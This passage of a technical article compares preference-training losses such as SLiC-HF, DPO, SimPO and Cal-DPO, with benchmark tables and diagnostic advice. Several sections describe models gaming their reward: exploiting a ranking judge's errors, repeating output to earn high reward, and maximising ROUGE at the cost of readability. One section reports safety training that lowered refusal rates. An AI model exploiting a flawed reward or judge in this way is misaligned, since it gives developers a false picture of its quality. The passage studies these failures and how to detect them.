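This judge also preferred the ordinary hinge on Reddit, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the judge that labeled its data. However, both judges were trained on the same human comparisons and could share a weakness, such as a bias toward longer summaries. Every judge favored DPO on dialogue.

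The human evaluation doesn't show whether DPO's loss or the normalized hinge is better, because in each test raters compared models trained with the same loss on different pairs. With rejection sampling, the average quality rating on Reddit was 4.02 for DPO's loss and 3.97 for the normalized hinge. On dialogue, it was 3.37 for DPO's loss and 3.60 for the hinge. The source of the pairs had a larger effect than the choice between these two losses. For an 11-billion-parameter model trained with DPO's loss, the win rate on dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2-L, rose from 52.80% with direct pairs to 66.79% with sample-and-rank and 70.26% with rejection sampling.

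Meng and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024, tuning each method separately on four starting models. The two "base" models had only supervised fine-tuning and trained on other models' answers from UltraFeedback. The two "instruct" models trained on their own answers, ranked by PairRM. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | SLiC-HF | CPO | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
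|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 6.2 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 26.9 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

DPO beat SLiC-HF with all four models. It also did better with three of the four on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding technical prompts. The two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on MT-bench, but that benchmark did not separate any of the methods well.

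Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) has almost the same loss as SLiC-HF, with raw likelihoods and a cross-entropy term, but it uses a logistic function instead of a hinge. CPO averages 18.3% over the four models and SLiC-HF averages 18.6%, so the hinge does not seem to be SLiC-HF's problem.

Raw likelihood is a more probable cause. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, its win rate on the base Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, close to SLiC-HF's 10.9%, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. This fits the earlier point that a loss on raw likelihoods has to favor long preferred answers, and it can evidently favor length too much. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood per token was 0.82 for this version of SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. DPO doesn't explicitly correct for length, but it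 measures likelihood relative to the starting model, which removes part of the bias.

Length normalization alone isn't enough, though. RRHF, which normalizes by length but has no margin, did little better than SLiC-HF except on the instruct version of Llama-3. SimPO with its margin set to zero still reached 16.8% on the base Mistral model, compared with 11.6% for RRHF. SimPO's logistic loss, whose gradient never reaches zero, may explain the difference, although RRHF also differs in having a cross-entropy term.

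DPO's lead varies between experiments. With the instruct version of Llama-3, it was 13.4 points in these results but only 3 points in the experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier, which used the same model and similar data. Tuning could account for much of the difference.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Researchers rarely tune older methods as carefully as their own. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. A developer therefore has to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation. A comparison that uses one setting for every loss may mostly measure which loss suits that setting.

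Li trained Qwen2.5 1.5B five times with each of 20 DPO variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A normalized hinge loss scored 49.87%, and ordinary DPO scored 49.76%. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

Hinge and logistic losses performed almost equally well, which agrees with the earlier results, but the broader conclusion is too strong. Given the reported spread between runs and a strict correction for testing many variants, the experiment would usually miss a difference of less than about 6 points. For 12 variants, a software fault also made all five runs end with identical training losses, so those runs weren't independent.

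SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points below DPO, probably because of its settings. Li set β to 0.1 and the margin γ to 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO's target gap in average log-likelihood per token is γ/β, which was 5 in Li's experiment and is at most 0.75 in the recommended range. A gap of 5 requires the average token of the better answer to be about 150 times as likely as that of the worse one. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO did best of the five methods compared, so a loss that does badly at one model size can do well at another.

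Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, not including SLiC's hinge, using a shared tuning procedure. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, too close to separate with 500 test posts. The eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. Tuning β alone had raised its win rate by 43.4 points, far more than any difference between the tuned losses.

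The losses did differ on general instructions with larger models. Four of them, including DPO and SimPO, are pairwise. The other four are pointwise, so they treat the preferred and the rejected answer independently. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would rank above all the pointwise ones about 1.4% of the time (one in 70). The same split appeared with Mistral 7B.

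Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Once a pair is in the right order, a pointwise loss can still shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, without improving their order. Such a shift doesn't reduce a pairwise loss, because the loss's two gradients cancel. Small models on hard tasks have no capacity to spare for these shifts, and on easy tasks there is enough for both shifting and ordering, so the difference should appear mainly between these extremes. The argument should also apply to SLiC's rank loss, which is pairwise. This is better evidence for pairwise training than anything in SLiC-HF, but it concerns the loss and not the judge.

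Spangher and colleagues did include SLiC. They gave every algorithm the same computing budget, generally enough to try three values for each of three settings, and ran more than 3,500 training runs. The table gives win rates against the starting model, judged by the 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N cloning is fine-tuning on the best of several candidates.

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Assistant dialogue |
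|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Rejection sampling (RSO) | 61% | 66% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so SLiC was no better than the model it started from. This conflicts with the 2023 human evaluation, where raters strongly preferred SLiC-HF to its starting model. Best-of-N cloning also beat SLiC here, although it resembles the further fine-tuning that SLiC-HF had beaten easily.

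The setup may have put SLiC at a disadvantage. Spangher and colleagues varied the weight of its cross-entropy term but not its margin. They chose the best runs partly by ROUGE, although SLiC-HF had improved human preference while slightly lowering ROUGE. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so its 21-point lead on Reddit summaries does not compare the two losses on the same pairs. The judge was also only 70% accurate. Still, the result suggests that SLiC is not guaranteed to work well, even with some tuning.

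### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Whether a method learns offline or online may matter more than its loss. Offline methods learn from pairs collected before training, while online methods, such as the online version of DPO, keep generating new texts from the current model and learn from judgments of those. SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank route takes its candidates from the model that training starts from, but it is still offline because the candidates stay fixed as the model changes.

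*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, found that online training clearly outperformed offline training. It tested several explanations for the gap, including that offline data cover too few kinds of answers or are of lower quality, and found that neither of these explained it alone. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing answers.

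That finding is a problem for calibration, because its loss trains the model to order two given texts. A model can learn to rank its old candidates correctly and still write new texts that none of its training pairs covered. Online training would generate those texts, have them judged and use the judgments to correct the model. The finding is also consistent with the poor ranking scores that preference-trained models got in the results described at the start, since many of those models write well.

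Online training does not require reinforcement learning in the classical sense. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. A semi-online version of DPO, which only periodically updates the model that generates the answers, came close to the online methods. Spangher and colleagues' results for online DPO and GRPO are consistent with this.

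Semi-online training is essentially calibration in repeated rounds, so a developer could keep SLiC's rank loss and periodically generate new candidates. Sun and colleagues found large second-round gains with SLiC-HF on Llama-3, which supports this, but so far the direct evidence for semi-online training comes from DPO. Semi-online training also suits agents that spend a long time on each task, because training can continue while the slower attempts finish.

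On tasks with checkable answers, the advantage of online training depends on how often the model succeeds. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1% for offline DPO. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%, and used 46 times as much compute. Li attributes the difference to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own correct solutions, which then gave it better examples. This resembles the two stages that Sun and colleagues described for preference data.

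The gain did not carry over to harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% with GRPO and 26.5% with DPO. Li thinks much of the difference on GSM8K came from learning to present answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. The comparison still shows an advantage on the task the models were trained on, which is often what a developer wants.

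Online training also gives a model more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward. Spangher and colleagues saw some models earn high rewards while repeating identical output. A program that checks a numerical answer is harder to exploit than a small reward model. This is one reason online reinforcement learning is a more natural choice for mathematics than for general preferences.

### What developers use

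For general preferences, DPO became the usual offline method. Direct alignment algorithms train on preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. Lambert describes SLiC-HF as the first modern one, but adds that it did not catch on. He lists Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 among the models trained with DPO. All three date from 2024, so they are better evidence of what developers had adopted by then than of what the leading laboratories use in late 2026.

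Reinforcement learning is the prominent approach for tasks with checkable answers. Li cites DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose developers showed that reinforcement learning alone could bring out sophisticated reasoning. Offline training remains attractive where each attempt is slow or expensive. For this reason, *OffSeeker* trains research agents with DPO, using a language model to score each saved attempt for its logic, factual accuracy and overall quality.

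Developers can use different methods for different tasks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, models trained only on tasks with checkable answers improved little or got worse on tasks without them, and vice versa. Training a model on one kind of task and then on the other improved it significantly.

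## Checking a calibrated model and recognizing failures

A falling loss shows only that the model is separating its training pairs, so it helps to run a few quick tests on new inputs to see whether its likelihoods have become more useful for choosing text.

### Signs that calibration worked

If a model assigns higher likelihood to better texts, a beam search with more beams should find better texts. Liu and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail at five beam widths.

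| Beams | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

When the number of beams rose from 4 to 100, BART lost 1.5 points and BRIO gained 0.45. That gain hardly justifies 25 times as many beams, but the direction of the change is a useful check on calibration. In the SLiC experiments, Zhao and colleagues also found that calibrated models kept improving with more candidates, although the gains shrank beyond 10, while fine-tuned models got worse past a certain number. On CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a small calibrated model with more candidates could even outperform a larger one while using less compute.

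Another good sign is that length normalization stops mattering. Removing it from the search lowered the fine-tuned SLiC model's combined ROUGE by about 5% and the calibrated model's by almost nothing. Removing it also affected repetition. The next table shows the percentage of summaries in which a word or phrase immediately repeats.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSUM | RedditTIFU-long | SAMSum |
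|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned, normalized search | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned, plain search | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Calibrated, normalized search | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Calibrated, plain search | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Length normalization made the fine-tuned model repeat itself more often, and calibration removed most of this repetition. The repetition rates are very low, and 0.20% on SAMSum is only one or two summaries, so the Reddit column is the most convincing evidence.

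A more direct test is the rank correlation between likelihoods and quality scores, which BRIO raised from 0.047 to 0.184. But each model ranked its own candidates, so the two correlations were measured on different texts. When both models ranked the same 16 candidates from PEGASUS, the correlation rose from 0.121 to 0.277. If likelihoods and scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.184 means likelihood puts only about 56% of random pairs in the right order, compared with 52% at 0.047.

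All of these tests measured quality with ROUGE, and chatbots normally sample their answers instead of using beam search. To test a chatbot, a developer could sample several answers to each prompt and have a judge compare the most likely one with one picked at random.

### Both likelihoods fall

Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of the better text in a pair from −12 to −20 and that of the worse text from −10 to −22. The better text now leads by 2, so a rank loss with a margin of 1 is zero. But the better text is also about 3,000 times less likely than before. The probability removed from both texts has gone to other texts, which the loss never compared.

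Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

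| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The last result is surprising because neither answer in the pair means "yes", but it follows from how the model computes probabilities. At each step, the model has a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding components. To separate "No" from "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector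 minus the "Never" vector.

For example, suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents agreement. If the hidden state moves in the direction (0.5, 1), each token's score changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 |
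| Yes | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

"Yes" gains three times as much as "No", because the subtraction removes the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share. Training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never" themselves, which helps "No", but not enough in the OLMo experiment.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two texts in a pair are to the model:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

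The CHES score is computed from H₊ and H₋, the sums of the hidden states over all positions of the preferred and rejected texts. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred texts lost more likelihood in groups with higher CHES scores and gained likelihood in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict these changes.

### Lost refusals in safety training

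Displacement can undo the behavior that training is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama-3 8B write two answers to each unsafe prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than compliance, and a preference model chose between the answers when both refused or both complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Training had lowered the probability of refusals in general, including the preferred ones.

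This matters for sample-and-rank calibration because candidates from one model often resemble each other. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers SLiC's hinge loss, although their experiments used only DPO and IPO. A hinge loss has zero gradient once a pair reaches the margin, so it should cause less displacement than a loss whose gradient never reaches zero, but it does not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues also note that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there.

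### Keeping the better text likely

The simplest remedy is to add a cross-entropy term on the preferred text, which prevented the drop in the refusal experiment. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering therefore works but discards most of the data. Training on a separate collection of answers, written by various models and labeled by people, also avoided the problem.

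Another approach gives each text its own target. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared terms to the DPO loss:

(c₊ − 1/(2β))² + (c₋ + 1/(2β))²

Here c₊ and c₋ are the changes in the two texts' log-likelihoods since the start of training. The "Cal" in the name refers to putting these changes on the same scale as a reward, not to ranking. With β at 0.1, the better text's log-likelihood should rise by 5 and the worse one's should fall by 5. In the example above, the changes were −8 and −12. Cal-DPO's pair loss, which depends only on the gap of 4, would be 0.02, but the squared terms would add 169 + 49 = 218.

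Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and science questions (ARC).

| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.13 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

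DPO made the model worse at mathematics, where the preferred answer is often the only correct one and lowering its probability hurts accuracy. Cal-DPO reversed this decline. SLiC's hinge loss, measured here relative to the starting model, came within about a point of Cal-DPO on mathematics without any extra term. Adding the squared terms to SLiC's loss also improved its results on assistant dialogue.

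The cross-entropy remedy lowered DPO's win rates in these experiments. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts with two baselines, DPO averaged a win rate of 64.4% on Reddit summaries and 64.3% on dialogue. Adding the cross-entropy of the preferred text reduced these to 62.3% and 60.3%, while Cal-DPO reached 67.5% and 69.1%. A developer should therefore add the term in response to a measured fall in likelihood and check its effect on quality.

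Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to a missing part of the DPO loss. They show that the loss, computed over all possible texts, has the same gradient as

−β × E[s(y) × log π(y)] + ½ × E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))]

The first part of the loss raises or lowers each text's likelihood according to s(y), the share of comparisons the text would win minus one half. The second part keeps the model near its starting point. It compares DPO's scores r for pairs of texts and is lowest when the two scores are equal. It needs no preference labels, so in principle it covers every possible text. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the labeled pairs, and lowering both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves the whole loss unchanged.

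Covering every text is impossible, so Guo and colleagues group all the unlabeled texts into a single item, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled texts. The version for preference pairs adds training comparisons in which each labeled text ties with this item. Since the item's probability stays close to 1 when answers are long, these ties pull each labeled text back towards its original likelihood.

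With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from DPO's 18.4% to 20.2% and the IFEval score from 19.2 to 29.0. The large IFEval gains in both papers suggest that uncontrolled likelihoods particularly harm a model's ability to follow exact instructions.

### Length grows

Average summary length grew from 23.6 words to about 38 with SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank method, and never stabilized with its direct method. Zhao and colleagues saw the calibration loss fall as expected with the direct method, so the loss alone did not reveal the unstable length.

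Falling likelihoods may be a third cause, because they move probability to texts unlike any in the training data. The other two, discussed earlier, are judges' preference for longer texts and the use of raw likelihoods.

Guo and colleagues found evidence for this third cause when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on assistant conversations. With DPO, answers became much longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred answers fell substantially. With their method, both stayed almost constant at the same β. But KTO, which learns from single texts and should not have this problem, also lengthened answers, from an average of 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Controlling likelihoods therefore does not guarantee stable length.

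Longer text is not always a failure, since SLiC-HF's summaries were longer but also better at similar length. Length is a warning sign when the average rises but quality at equal length does not improve. A developer can then add length normalization to the loss, stop training earlier, or balance the training pairs so that the better text is the shorter one about half the time. Filtering pairs by the unadjusted CHES score can worsen the problem, because low-scoring pairs often have a longer preferred text.

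### The model exploits the judge

A judge's ranking reflects both the quality of the texts and the judge's own errors, and calibration trains the model on both. Suppose a judge's score for each candidate is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight candidates will, on average, score about 2 points above the mean. Only half of that is real, because selecting by score favors errors in a text's favor as much as it favors quality. If a model learned to write like the selected candidates, the same judge would report an improvement of about 2 points, while a judge with unrelated errors would report about 1.

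The problem therefore can't be detected when the same judge ranks the training pairs and evaluates the result. SLiC-HF used its ranking model for both, so its 86% win rate may overstate the improvement, although human raters confirmed an improvement.

The same risk applies to automatic scores. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier system that used reinforcement learning to maximize ROUGE and produced summaries that were not always readable.

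A second judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. A developer should keep at least one judge out of training and checkpoint selection, preferably one trained on different data. If the model's win rate keeps rising under the training judge but stalls or falls under the independent judge, further training is probably teaching the model to exploit the training judge's errors. The developer can then return to an earlier checkpoint, or collect human labels on the model's current output and retrain the judge.

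### The ranking is not learned

Preference-trained models often give the rejected text a higher likelihood than the preferred one. To find out why, Chen and colleagues followed individual pairs through DPO training. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because training widened the gaps in pairs that were already in the right order.

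The explanation lies in DPO's use of the starting model. If the starting model's log-likelihood for the worse text is c higher than for the better one, DPO puts the pair in the right order only when its loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(βc)

Every pair begins with a loss of 0.693. With β at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.598 if c is 2, to 0.127 if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Large values of c are common when the better text is longer, and training usually stops long before the loss on such pairs falls that far.

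Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would reach. For Zephyr 7B DPO on one dataset, it was 99% at the median of the β values they tried, but the real model scored 42%. DPO's objective therefore allows a good ranking, but ordinary training does not achieve it. SLiC's rank loss does not have DPO's reference-model offset, so a pair with zero loss is always in the right order. If the model fails to learn the ranking, the loss is high or accuracy on new pairs is poor.

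Two measures of accuracy are easy to confuse when checking a calibrated model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines DPO's accuracy as how often training has raised the preferred text's probability relative to the other's. A pair can pass this test even if the worse text is still more likely. Chen and colleagues consider it more useful in practice to compare the likelihoods directly, because the model generates text from its likelihoods, not from how much training changed them. Developers should report which accuracy they measured.

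### Should training focus on misranked pairs?

Two later papers propose opposite remedies in response to these findings. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p is the probability that the model's DPO scores assign to the correct preference. With γ = 0.05, a pair with p = 0.01 gets about 61% of its usual gradient, and a pair with p = 0.9 gets 99%. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.2% to 54.7% with Llama-3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% with a Mistral base model.

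Giving misranked pairs more weight instead made results worse than ordinary DPO. However, that version changed the weights far more, because it used an exponent of 1 rather than 0.05, so the comparison does not show whether the direction or the size of the change made the results worse. FocalPO also uses likelihood ratios to identify misranked pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues used the likelihoods themselves.

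*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) gives misranked pairs a stronger training signal. It adds a margin to SimPO that is zero for pairs whose gap is above the training batch's average and grows as the gap falls further below it. The table compares AMaPO with DPO and SimPO on a Llama-3 8B base model. The first two columns give accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers the better answer when its style is more attractive than the other answer's (easy) or less attractive (hard).

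| Method | Easy | Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 15.0% | 18.2% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 25.4% | 26.4% |

All three models score far below chance on the hard pairs, so they rank mostly by style. An average over easy and hard pairs would hide this, which is a good reason to break down ranking accuracy by type of pair.

The evidence for the adaptive margin is weaker on the instruction-tuned Llama-3, where the full method reached 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A version without the adaptive scaling reached 47.2%, and one that kept a margin on correctly ranked pairs reached 48.6%. Deng and colleagues treat length-normalized and raw comparisons as equivalent, but they are equivalent only for texts of equal length, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

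Neither paper settles which pairs should get more weight. A pair may look misranked because the model has yet to learn a distinction it contains, or because its label is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that hard-to-learn pairs were much longer than easy ones, and that easy pairs generally had less ambiguous labels. It is therefore sensible to read a sample of the misranked pairs before changing the loss.

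### When better ranking makes worse text

A model can also get better at ranking while its writing gets worse. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose at first, but as the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so stopping training at the lowest loss would have been too late.

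*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to rely on win rate, proving that it is the only type of evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how common each prompt and answer is in the data. Win rate also tests a model on texts it does write, while ranking accuracy tests it on texts it may never write. However, a win rate is reliable only if the judge is.

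### What to log and when to stop

Before training, a developer should set aside some inputs and a few hundred human-labeled pairs, then record the following at each checkpoint.

1. **The log-likelihoods of the better and worse texts, separately.** If the better texts become less likely on average, read some new outputs to see where the probability has gone. Stop if those outputs are worse, and add a cross-entropy term or remove pairs of very similar texts.
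2. **The average length and repetition rate of generated texts.** Stop if length keeps rising without better quality among texts of similar length.
3. **Agreement with the held-out human pairs.** Compare likelihoods directly, and report pairs with a longer and a shorter preferred text separately. If agreement doesn't improve, check the labels and the loss, but don't keep training only to raise this figure.
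4. **The win rate from an independent judge.** Keep the checkpoint where it is highest, even if the loss or the training judge's win rate continues to improve.
5. **A blind human comparison with the starting model.** Run this on the chosen checkpoint, with the texts in random order and without model names. With 100 comparisons and no ties, a result of 60 to 40 is about the smallest lead that is distinguishable from chance.
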